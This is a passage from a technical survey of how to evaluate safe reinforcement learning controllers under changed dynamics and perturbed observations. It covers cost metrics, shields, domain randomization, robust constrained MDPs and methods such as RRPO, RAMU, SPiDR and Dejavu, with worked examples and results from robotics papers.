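$$\text{cost rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, fed false observations to a simulated drone. As they raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost rate rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets, so judging by episode cost alone would have made larger errors look safer.

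The cost rate fails in the opposite case. If a car drives 299 clean steps and then has a fatal crash with a cost of 1, its rate is only 1 in 300. When a small physical robot left the track in their trials, Fan and colleagues therefore counted each step it could no longer drive as a violation.

### How often and how badly an episode exceeds the limit

An average can stay below the limit while many episodes exceed it. The violation probability is

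$$p_{\text{viol}} = \Pr(C > d),$$

which testers estimate by the share of episodes with a cost above $d$. If any unsafe event is unacceptable, $d$ is 0. With a limit of 25, costs of 26 and 2,600 count equally, so this metric gives no idea of severity. Tetteh and Fleming add a catastrophe rate, the share of episodes that cost more than four times the limit. In unseen traffic scenes of medium difficulty, their method cut this rate from 41% to 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 5 to 26 percentage points, even with 100 test episodes.

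A high quantile describes severity more directly. The quantile

$$q_\alpha = \inf\{x : \Pr(C \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

is the cost that a share $\alpha$ of episodes do not exceed. If $q_{0.95} = 60$, at least 95% of episodes cost 60 or less, but the rest could cost 61 or 6,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over that tail:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\nu \Big( \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \nu)\big] \Big).$$

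With $\alpha = 0.95$ and a continuous distribution of costs, the conditional value at risk is the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimate uses only about five of them.

Sootla and colleagues show why the spread of costs across trajectories matters. They ran each of five trained policies on 100 trajectories and plotted quartiles and outliers as well as means. On a simulated double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method kept average cost within the limit by pursuing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their costs therefore varied widely, and some trajectories looked like those of an unconstrained agent. The dynamics were deterministic, so randomness in the physics did not cause this variation.

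Rare violations also require many episodes to detect. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero violations in 100 episodes are still consistent with a true violation rate of about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. Splitting episodes among many conditions weakens the evidence about each one. Chen and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition for each trained policy, so a policy with no violations in a condition could still have a true rate of up to 14% there.

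The calculation assumes independent episodes, but Tetteh and Fleming's 100 test episodes came from five trained policies with 20 episodes each, and episodes from the same policy share its weaknesses. When policies differ a lot between training runs, adding runs helps more than adding episodes. With three runs per method, the one-sided permutation test that Tetteh and Fleming used cannot give a p-value below 0.05, because six runs can be divided into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways.

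### A ten-environment example

Most robustness tests use several environments, such as ten levels of friction. Let $J_C^{P_j}$ be the expected cost in environment $j$ of $m$. Three summaries are common:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} J_C^{P_j}, \qquad \text{share satisfied} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[J_C^{P_j} \le d\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_j J_C^{P_j}.$$

Suppose two policies are tested in ten environments with a cost limit of 25. Policy A incurs a cost of 10 in nine environments and 120 in the tenth, while policy B incurs a cost of 24 in all ten.

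| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 21 | 24 | A |
| Share of environments within the limit | 90% | 100% | B |
| Worst-environment cost | 120 | 24 | B |

Both means are below 25, so if only mean cost were reported, both policies would pass and A would rank first. But A's cost in one environment is almost five times the limit. If that environment is an icy road, A is dangerous whenever the road is icy.

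The share satisfied doesn't measure the size of a violation, so it would stay at 90% whether A's worst cost were 26 or 12,000. The worst case does measure severity, but it depends on a single environment, which may be very unlikely or have a noisy cost estimate. An untested eleventh environment could also be worse. None of these figures shows how much the cost varies between episodes in the same environment. Reporting all ten costs, with the return and violation probability for each environment, avoids most of these problems.

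The mean also gives all ten environments equal weight. If the tenth occurs once in a thousand trips, A's expected cost per trip is about 10.1, much lower than B's. The choice between them still depends on whether the harm in the rare case is tolerable, which can't be judged from an average.

The safety generalization gap compares the original environment with unseen ones:

$$G = J_C^{\text{unseen}} - J_C^{\text{train}}.$$

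*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) introduces this gap for simulated diabetes patients, using clinical measures in place of cost. Seven of eight algorithms did worse on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, did slightly better, but it kept blood sugar in the target range only 37% of the time on the training patient and 39% on the others. These results show the measure's main weakness, which is that a small gap is not evidence of safety unless the test also reports performance in both the training and test conditions.

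### Measuring the shield itself

For an agent with a shield or safety policy, the intervention rate is the share of steps on which the executed action differs from the task policy's proposal:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[a_t \neq a_t^{\text{task}}\big].$$

The intervention rate is ambiguous on its own, since a low rate can mean that the task policy is safe or that the shield misses dangerous actions, and a high rate can mean frequent danger or an overcautious shield. It is more informative alongside the violation probability. If friction drops and violations rise while the intervention rate stays flat, the shield is probably failing to detect the new danger. For filters that correct actions slightly at almost every step, the average size of the correction, $\|a_t - a_t^{\text{task}}\|$, is more useful. Some shields first run a quick test and simulate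 the future only if the test detects possible danger. Their trigger rate includes every step with a full check, even if the action doesn't change, so it measures computing effort more than interference.

Runtime matters because a correct decision can come too late. If $\tau_t$ is the time needed to choose the action at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between actions, the agent needs

$$\max_t \tau_t \le \Delta t .$$

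A robot that acts 50 times per second has 20 milliseconds per decision. A shield that averages 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 60 will sometimes miss that deadline, perhaps in the complicated situations where its check takes longest. To measure how much such delays can matter, Chen and colleagues delayed a simulated humanoid's actions by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest task scores lasted the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. A benchmark that pauses the simulator while the shield computes would not capture this effect.

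### Measuring an attack on the observations

When a tester deliberately chooses the observation errors, the comparison is between the same policy with and without them. Liu and colleagues define two metrics for a perturbation $\nu$:

$$\text{effectiveness} = J_C(\pi \circ \nu) - J_C(\pi), \qquad \text{stealthiness} = J(\pi \circ \nu) - J(\pi).$$

An attack's effectiveness is the increase in cost it causes, and its stealthiness is the change in return. An attack counts as effective if the cost rises and stealthy if the return does not fall. Stealthiness matters because an operator who monitors only task performance would notice nothing wrong.

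Fan and colleagues tested an attack in a driving simulator, where cost was the number of steps above 10 km/h. At the largest perturbation budget, the attack raised average cost from 0.01 to 11.93, an effectiveness of 11.92, and lowered return from 256.5 to 246.7, a stealthiness of −9.8. The attack is therefore not stealthy by the strict definition, but a 4% drop in return would be easy to overlook.

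Effectiveness does not depend on the cost limit $d$. If the limit is 25, an attack that raises cost from 2 to 20 has an effectiveness of 18 but leaves the policy within the limit, while an attack that raises cost from 24 to 30 has an effectiveness of only 6 but pushes the policy over it. Testing whether the agent stays safe therefore also requires comparing its cost under attack, $J_C(\pi \circ \nu)$, with $d$.

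### Sweeps and held-out conditions

The most common test for changed dynamics is a sweep, in which the tester varies one physical parameter step by step and plots the result at each value. In several tasks, Chen and colleagues raise or lower gravity by 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40% from its training value. Across their whole set of tests, robust algorithms outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level but only 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale normalized by task return.

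The range needs to extend to where agents fail, because a sweep can't rank agents that all pass every test. It also can't show where safety ended if every agent fails throughout. Single-parameter sweeps also miss the effects of combined changes. When Chen and colleagues combined changes in dynamics with other faults such as delays, two of the strongest algorithms did worse than under any single fault and lost more than half their original score. The braking example, which combined a wet road with a faulty sensor, was a small case of the same problem.

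Another protocol holds some conditions out of training. If an agent trains on friction values from 0.6 to 1.0, a test at an omitted value of 0.75 is in-distribution because it lies inside the training range, while a test at 0.3 is out-of-distribution. Passing the in-distribution test does not imply passing the other. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this distinction with tasks instead of physics. In its in-distribution tests, a robot had to respect target speeds omitted from training. In its out-of-distribution tests, goals and obstacles lay near the edges of the arena instead of near the center, as in training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a shield on 100 out-of-distribution tasks of this kind. Moving an obstacle does not change friction or mass, so success on these tasks is weak evidence of robustness to changed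 dynamics.

Held-out test sets can also contain training scenarios by accident. Tetteh and Fleming found that one driving simulator, at its default setting of 100 scenarios, reused training scenarios for their test seeds without warning. They raised the number to 10,000 to keep the two sets separate. With the default setting, a policy could have looked good on test roads that it had already driven in training.

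### Sweeps over the size of an observation error

For perturbed observations, testers try a range of values for the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Each value is meaningful only for a particular task and scale, so an agent that withstands $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on one task is not necessarily more robust than an agent that fails at 0.01 on another. Fan and colleagues used budgets of 0.003 to 0.007 in the driving simulator and up to 0.20 for simulated cars and drones, because they applied them to unscaled sensor values.

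Random and chosen errors of the same maximum size can give very different results for the same agent. On a task where a car circles inside a boundary, Fan and colleagues compared an ordinary constrained policy with three that had trained on perturbed observations. With random errors of up to 0.1, the ordinary policy had a constraint cost of 48 per episode, and the others had between 0.1 and 15. With chosen errors of up to 0.1, the ordinary policy's cost was 96.8 and the others' were 65 to 72. Training on perturbed observations therefore reduced the cost by at least two thirds under random errors, but by at most about a third under chosen errors.

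Attack algorithms search for harmful errors but can miss the worst one, so the highest cost they find is a lower bound on the worst case. Fan and colleagues' attack had no access to the policy's internals, yet in 7 of 15 combinations of task and budget it caused higher cost than two attacks that used the policy's own cost and reward estimates. Testers who use experiments to claim worst-case safety should therefore try several attacks and report the most harmful.

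### Shared benchmarks and an early comparison

Robust-Gymnasium, the 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, gives researchers common tasks for testing robustness. Nine of its more than sixty tasks are safety tasks, in which walking and running robots must respect constraints such as staying under a speed limit or not falling over. Not every task supports every type of disturbance. Testers can apply disturbances during both training and testing, or only during testing, so that the agent faces disturbances it wasn't trained on.

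The published experiments with safe algorithms cover only part of the range the benchmark permits. Gu and colleagues trained two constrained algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walking robot, with Gaussian noise on the actions or on the reported cost. CRPO got worse quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without it. The noise was present during both training and testing, so these results show how well the algorithms learn in noisy conditions, not how a policy trained without noise performs when noise is first added during testing. Neither algorithm uses a shield.

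In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used four algorithms to train agents to balance a pole on a cart without disturbances. They then tested the agents with disturbances to the actions, the observations or the dynamics. To disturb the dynamics, they applied a tapping force to the top of the pole. The disturbances included random noise, single jolts and repeating waves, and they increased the size of each until all the agents failed.

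The agents were generally more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or dynamics. However, a brief error in the observations hardly mattered, even when it was very large, while a repeating wave in them soon brought performance to zero. Two of the four algorithms trained agents against an adversary, but overall these agents did no better than those trained with ordinary PPO.

The ranking of the three kinds of disturbance has limited meaning because they have no common scale. Action disturbances are forces on the cart in newtons, while observation errors are in metres, radians and their rates of change. The study was a useful early systematic comparison, but it measured only return, so it gives no evidence on whether agents stay within a cost limit.

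### Conditions for a fair comparison

To isolate a shield's effect at test time, a tester should run the same frozen task policy with and without the shield, on the same starting states and disturbances. If the base policies differ, they could account for a difference in safety. Kwon and colleagues run this test for all eight of their algorithms and also compare against a simple rule-based shield.

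Removing the shield is an unfair test if the task policy trained behind it, because the result mainly shows how much the policy depends on the shield. The relevant comparison is then with a constrained policy that learned to be safe on its own from the same amount of training data, including the data used to train the fallback policy. In the wheeled-robot experiments of Oh and colleagues, a baseline trained only as long as the task policy would have seen less than a tenth of the experience used to train the complete shielded agent.

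The agents being compared should also have access to the same information. A shield that receives the true friction coefficient has an advantage over an unshielded policy that must infer it from motion. Both should receive the true value as an input during testing if it will be available after deployment, and neither should if it won't be.

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) show how much prior knowledge can matter, although they compare only unshielded policies. They built every method on the same constrained algorithm and tested the policies on five robot tasks with altered physics. Their own method needs no special access because it trains on recorded transitions, which it makes slightly worse. The table gives reward and cost relative to standard constrained training.

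| Training method | Tests within the cost limit | Reward | Cost | Special access during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| Adversary that takes over 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | An adversary acting in the environment |
| Domain randomization, parameter that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | An adjustable simulator |
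| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | An adjustable simulator |

The two versions of domain randomization differ only in which parameter varied during training. The version that varied the right parameter, which requires knowing in advance which one will change, was safe in 76% of tests, compared with 55% for the other version. It had also trained on half of the test range. If researchers gave this knowledge to a shield but not to the baseline, they could mistake the benefit of the extra information for a benefit of the shield's design.

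Finally, both agents need the same cost limit, and the tester should account for any safety margin. A shield that intervenes well before the limit may beat a constrained policy trained to just meet it, only because the shield is more cautious. The constrained policy can also be made more cautious, for example by training it with a limit of 15 and testing it with a limit of 25. The tester can separate caution from better design by training the baseline at several limits, running the shield at several thresholds and comparing their returns at equal cost under the same disturbance. If the shielded agent still has a higher return, its advantage doesn't come from caution alone.

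## Changed dynamics: constrained policies without a shield

A constrained policy learns to stay under its cost limit in one set of dynamics, and the effect of even a small error in those dynamics can add up over an episode. Suppose a simulated robot never falls, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step and then incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, this one-percentage-point difference in next-state probabilities raises the expected discounted cost from 0 to about 50, half of the largest possible value of 100.

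Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound this effect. If the two environments differ only in their dynamics, then

$$J_C^{P}(\pi) \le J_C^{P^0}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta(\pi),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. $\Delta(\pi)$ is the average difference between the real and simulated next-state probabilities (in total variation), over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. For the falling robot $\Delta$ is 0.01, and the bound permits an increase of 99, about twice the true one.

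Since $\Delta$ depends on the policy, training can widen the gap. *SPiDR* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy may often visit states where the simulator underestimates the cost. The best policy for a tempting problem also leaves little room for error, because it already uses up the whole cost limit. The remedies in this section all make the policy more cautious during training, and nothing checks its actions afterwards.

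### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy across many simulator settings. The designer chooses a distribution $\mu$ over physical parameters $\xi$, such as friction, mass or motor strength. The training program draws settings from $\mu$, runs the policy in each simulator and updates it on the combined data. With a cost limit, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J^{P_\xi}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_C^{P_\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d .$$

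Domain randomization has worked well on physical robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a quadrotor that flew on a policy trained in randomized simulated scenes, and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training on randomization ranges that widened as the policy improved. On four-legged robots, however, randomizing the dynamics was not enough. Engineers first had to improve the simulator's motor model, and then randomized only what remained uncertain. Kwon and colleagues, who measured the safety generalization gap on unseen diabetes patients, say that studies of domain randomization have mainly looked at reward.

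For safety, the constraint has an obvious weakness: it limits an average over simulators. Policy A in the earlier ten-environment example would satisfy it, despite a cost of 120 in one environment. As and colleagues show that there is a further problem, which remains even if the policy is within the limit in every simulator. Their counterexample has three states and two actions:

- The agent starts in $s_0$ and chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$. It then moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$ and stays there forever.
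- Each step in $s_1$ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The other two states bring neither.
- In every simulator, $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta$ and $a_2$ with probability $\tfrac12$.
- In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\eta$.

The number $\eta$ can be anything above 0 and up to ¼, so the simulators can be arbitrarily close to reality. The cost limit is $d = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\tfrac12 + \eta)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the limit is 4.95 and the expected costs are as follows.

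| Action in $s_0$ | Cost in every simulator | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| $a_2$ | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Domain randomization always chooses $a_1$, because $a_1$ earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in the simulators. In reality $a_1$ breaks the limit, and the only safe policy is to choose $a_2$ every time. A different distribution $\mu$ would not help, since all the simulators have the same error.

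The counterexample proves that closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the cost limit, but it doesn't imply that violations are large. The excess cost is $\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks as the simulators improve. Training with a stricter limit of 4.50 would also lead the agent to choose $a_2$, but the designer would have to know $\eta$, the size of the simulators' error, to pick that limit.

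### Planning for the worst dynamics in a set

A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the average with a worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition functions, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J^{P}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_C^{P}(\pi) \le d .$$

A policy that satisfies this constraint stays within the limit under all dynamics in the set. There is no guarantee for dynamics outside it.

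Finding the worst case is hard if $\mathcal{P}$ can have any shape. Most methods therefore assume rectangularity, which means that the environment can choose the next-state distribution separately for every state and action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a} .$$

The worst case for a whole episode then breaks up into one small problem per state and action:

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_C(s')\big],$$

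where $V_C(s')$ is the worst-case future cost from the next state. An algorithm can solve this equation by repeated updates, much as it would for known dynamics. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that general uncertainty sets lose the convenient properties of ordinary decision processes, and that rectangularity makes efficient computation of optimal policies possible again.

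The drawback of a rectangular uncertainty set is extra caution. If a road's friction is unknown but the same everywhere, only one number is uncertain. But a rectangular set also contains roads that are icy wherever the car brakes and dry wherever it accelerates. A policy that plans for such roads will be more careful than any single friction value requires.

### Why a penalty weight may not be enough

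Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, which means that with the best penalty weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Strong duality holds for ordinary constrained decision processes under mild conditions, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that it can fail when the dynamics are uncertain.

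Their example has two states. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step in $s_0$ and nothing in $s_1$, but it must visit $s_1$ often enough, as a robot might have to visit a charger. Action $a_0$ keeps the agent in $s_0$. Action $a_1$ keeps it there with probability $p$ and otherwise moves it to $s_1$, from which it always returns on the next step. The value of $p$ lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the discount factor is 0.5.

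The worst $p$ for the reward is 0.25, because the agent then leaves $s_0$ most often. The worst $p$ for the visiting requirement is 0.75, because the agent then seldom reaches $s_1$. If the discounted number of visits must be at least 0.1, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give these results:

| How often the agent chooses $a_1$ in $s_0$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits to $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|
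| Never | 2.000 | 0 |
| 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Always | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the requirement. A Lagrangian method maximizes the reward plus a weight times the visits, and no weight makes the middle policy the best choice. If $p$ were known, reward and visits would always add up to 2, since the agent is in exactly one of the two states at each step, and the trade-off between them would be a straight line. But reward and visits have different worst cases, so the trade-off curve lies below the straight line between its ends, and the weighted sum is always highest at one of those ends. The method never chooses $a_1$ and misses the requirement if the weight is below about 2.45, while with a larger weight it always chooses $a_1$ and gives up reward for visits that it doesn't need.

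The loss in this example is small, as the penalized problem has a value of 1.755, 1.6% above the 1.727 that the middle policy achieves. Ma and colleagues note that a gap between the two values does not rule out convergence to the best policy, and that other researchers proved strong duality for a different class of policies. The result removes a standard proof that Lagrangian methods work, but does not show that they usually fail.

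Ma and colleagues propose Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), an algorithm that uses no penalty weight. At each iteration it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case constraint values. If the policy violates a constraint, the next update improves only that constraint's value. If the constraints hold but the reward is below the best value recorded so far, the update improves the reward. Otherwise the algorithm stores the policy and raises its reward target.

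After $T$ iterations, the loss of reward and the constraint violation are both at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. More training does not shrink the second term, so the guarantee is weak for large uncertainty sets. The first version of the proof omitted this term, an error found in public review.

The experiments were small. In a grid world, the agent trained on firm ground and was tested on slippery ground. RRPO learned a longer, safer path. CRPO, which also switches between reward and constraint updates but ignores uncertainty, learned the shortest path. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO had much lower cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger. Only one test, on a simulated running robot with an energy limit, included a Lagrangian method that also planned for the worst case. RRPO earned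 more reward than this method.

### Training on slightly altered transitions

Worst-case training usually needs a simulator with adjustable physics or an adversary that interferes with the robot. Two methods from 2023 need neither, because they collect ordinary data in one environment and alter only the next states used to estimate future reward and cost.

In Optimal Transport Perturbations, the uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution within a certain optimal transport cost of the observed one. This cost is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability from state to state. Queeney and colleagues proved that the worst distribution in the set can be found by shifting each recorded next state. Their implementation changes a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ into

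$$\tilde s' = s + (s' - s)(1 + \delta),$$

separately for each coordinate. One neural network chooses $\delta$ to lower the estimated reward, and another chooses it to raise the estimated cost. The average size of $\delta$ is 2%. If a joint turned by 10 degrees, for example, the cost estimate might use 10.2 degrees. The robot never enters the altered states, so this adds no danger during training. An adversary does add danger: on two tasks with a four-legged robot, adversarial training had the highest training cost of all the methods. (Adversaries can also be used to train a separate safety policy.)

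Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use random changes to the dynamics instead of the worst one. Their method, RAMU, draws five altered versions of each next state, in which each coordinate moves up to 20% more or less than it originally did. It then takes a weighted average of the five cost estimates that favors the higher ones. With the published settings, the highest estimate gets a weight of about 0.46 and the lowest about 0.06. Queeney and Benosman proved that such an average is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution over dynamics, which is a milder requirement than planning for the worst dynamics.

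The researchers tested both methods in the same way, on five tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 100 unsafe steps. For each method, they trained five policies per task in one environment, except for domain randomization, which used several environments. They then varied a physical parameter and recorded how often the policies stayed within the limit.

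In the previous section's comparison, the share of tests within the limit ranged from 51% for standard constrained training to 88% for an adversary that took over 10% of the time. Three further versions fell between these extremes:

| Training method | Tests within the cost limit | Reward relative to standard constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that takes over 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 |
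| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 |
| RAMU, plain average of the five estimates | 74% | 1.05 |

Most of RAMU's improvement over standard training came from the random changes, which raised the share from 51% to 74%. Giving more weight to bad outcomes added another six percentage points.

Only the stronger adversary earned less reward on average than standard training, by 5%. Safety still involved some loss of reward, because these averages cover altered environments, where the standard policies often did badly. In the original environment, Optimal Transport Perturbations usually earned less than standard training. Domain randomization earned 14% more than standard training, and compared with domain randomization, Optimal Transport Perturbations earned about 7% less and RAMU about 5% less.

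*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on altered dynamics and limits the peak cost instead of the total. On a simulated running robot, its policy stayed below the threshold and earned the most reward of the methods compared. But the test perturbation was 1.5, smaller than the 2.0 used in training, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would handle shifts larger than the designer expected.

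### SPiDR: a penalty for uncertain predictions

SPiDR keeps domain randomization but adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions vary. As and colleagues start from a bound like the one at the beginning of this section, in which the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term for the simulators' errors. Nobody can measure those errors without real data, so SPiDR estimates them from the spread of the simulators' predictions:

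1. It runs the policy in randomized simulators, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. At each step, it gives the current state and action to $n$ further simulators with different settings.
3. It computes $v(s,a)$, the variance of their predicted next states, summed over all coordinates.
4. It replaces the cost with $\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \beta\, v(s,a)$ and trains the policy with any constrained algorithm.

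The weight $\beta$ sets how cautious the policy is. On a simulated four-legged robot, $v$ rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped. On a cart-pole, it was highest when the cart pushed hard while the pole was near upright, where a small difference in force can determine which way the pole falls. The penalty therefore discourages risky actions in particular states rather than making the policy equally cautious everywhere. With $n$ of at least 8, the policies met the limit in all three tasks used to test this setting. Training with $n$ up to 32 took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization.

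As and colleagues proved that the policy is safe in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors and some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included. But $v$ measures how much the predictions vary, not how far they are from reality. In the three-state counterexample, all the simulators are identical, so $v$ reflects only the randomness of the move out of $s_0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the right weight $\beta$ is exactly 1.8. A smaller $\beta$ still lets the agent choose $a_1$ some of the time, and a larger one leaves no policy within the limit. Real tasks usually have more slack than this deliberately tight example, but they still need a weight that matches the unknown error.

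#### Simulated tests

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks whose physics differed between training and testing. For the walker, motor strength varied in training, but torso length changed only in the test. For a race car, the training simulator left out tire forces and detailed motor behavior, which the test simulator included. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks. Domain randomization and training in a single environment failed to meet it in any. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the walking and balancing tasks but much worse on the race car.

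Domain randomization was at a disadvantage here because the tests changed parameters that stayed fixed in training. Queeney and colleagues had earlier shown that it hardly improves safety when it varies the wrong parameter. A wider training range doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and domain randomization still exceeded the limit. But varying the throttle doesn't make up for the missing tire forces, so this result doesn't show what would happen with a wide range of the right parameter.

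#### Tests on physical robots

The physical tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The car incurred a cost for leaving its area or hitting an obstacle, with a higher cost for faster collisions. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where its legs could collide. Each policy ran for five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

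Policies trained with domain randomization met both limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real robots. SPiDR met the limits on both robots. On the car, it also earned more reward than domain randomization, whose policies drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward from simulation to reality. With RAMU, the Go1 followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but RAMU was trained in a single simulator, without the randomization that SPiDR used.

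Training with a stricter cost limit is a simpler way to add caution. On the real car, As and colleagues tested policies trained with limits of 7.5 and 0. Both limits lowered the cost but left it above the real limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation.

#### Choosing the penalty weight

As and colleagues describe SPiDR as safe "zero-shot", meaning from the first real trial, but they use the real robot to choose $\beta$. They start with a large weight and lower it over later trials to recover reward, until the real cost comes close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, and they leave the designer to choose that weight from knowledge of the simulator.

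Other researchers report that SPiDR is safe but can be too cautious. Tangri and Calliess tested it against their own method on three simulated benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each. SPiDR stayed within the limit on all three but earned less reward than their method, and they had to tune its penalty for each target environment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that the penalty can become too conservative and hinder learning when the range of possible dynamics is large.

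### What the designer must know about the shift

All these methods need some knowledge of the shift before training starts, but they need it in different forms.

| Method | What the designer has to choose or provide |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | An adjustable simulator, the parameters that may change and their ranges |
| Robust constrained decision process, including RRPO | An uncertainty set that contains the real dynamics |
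| Optimal Transport Perturbations | The size of the changes and a measure of distance between states |
| RAMU | A distribution of changes and a degree of risk aversion |
| SPiDR | Adjustable simulators close to reality and a penalty weight |

The 2023 methods make the least specific assumptions, because the designer doesn't have to name a physical parameter, but they still assume a form for the shift. Both multiply the recorded movement by a factor, so a coordinate that didn't move in the recorded step stays where it was. These implementations therefore don't cover a gust of wind that pushes a stationary robot, however large a change they allow. A simulator could include the gust, but only if the designer thought of it.

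Tangri and Calliess replace some of this foresight with data from the target environment. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy is already operating there. It records that policy's trajectories and reweights them by how likely the new policy would be to take the same actions. It then uses the reweighted trajectories to calculate an upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost, and deploys the new policy only if the bound is below the limit. A poor simulator therefore makes approval slower but does not weaken the guarantee.

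With a permitted failure probability of 10% over the whole sequence of deployments, Dejavu stayed safe in the three benchmarks and earned more reward than SPiDR. CPO, trained directly in the target environment, earned the most but often exceeded the safety limit. Dejavu had a large data budget of 10 million steps for two benchmarks and 1 million for the third, and the target environments were also simulators. The guarantee also requires the target dynamics to stay fixed, so approval based on data from a dry road would not cover the same road in the rain.

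## Changed dynamics: shields that estimate or bound the new dynamics

A constrained policy's level of caution is fixed during training, whereas a shield keeps calculating while the agent runs. A shield can estimate the new dynamics, for example by using a car's behavior on a wet road to correct a model learned on dry roads. It can also bound them in advance by using a model that already includes wet roads. Some designs do both.

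Giving the policy the new parameters is not enough. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) trained six constrained algorithms, including CPO, CUP, RCPO and two versions of Sauté RL, on simulated robots whose gravity, mass and friction changed from episode to episode. Although the policies received the changed values as inputs, one robot's total cost rose from 18.0 with fixed physics to 38.4 with changing physics, and its return fell from 25.9 to 16.5.

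### Estimating the dynamics with a function encoder

Their own method, Adaptive Shielding, doesn't receive the parameters and has to work out their effects from the robot's movements. It predicts the next state with a function encoder, which is a weighted sum of $k$ neural networks:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

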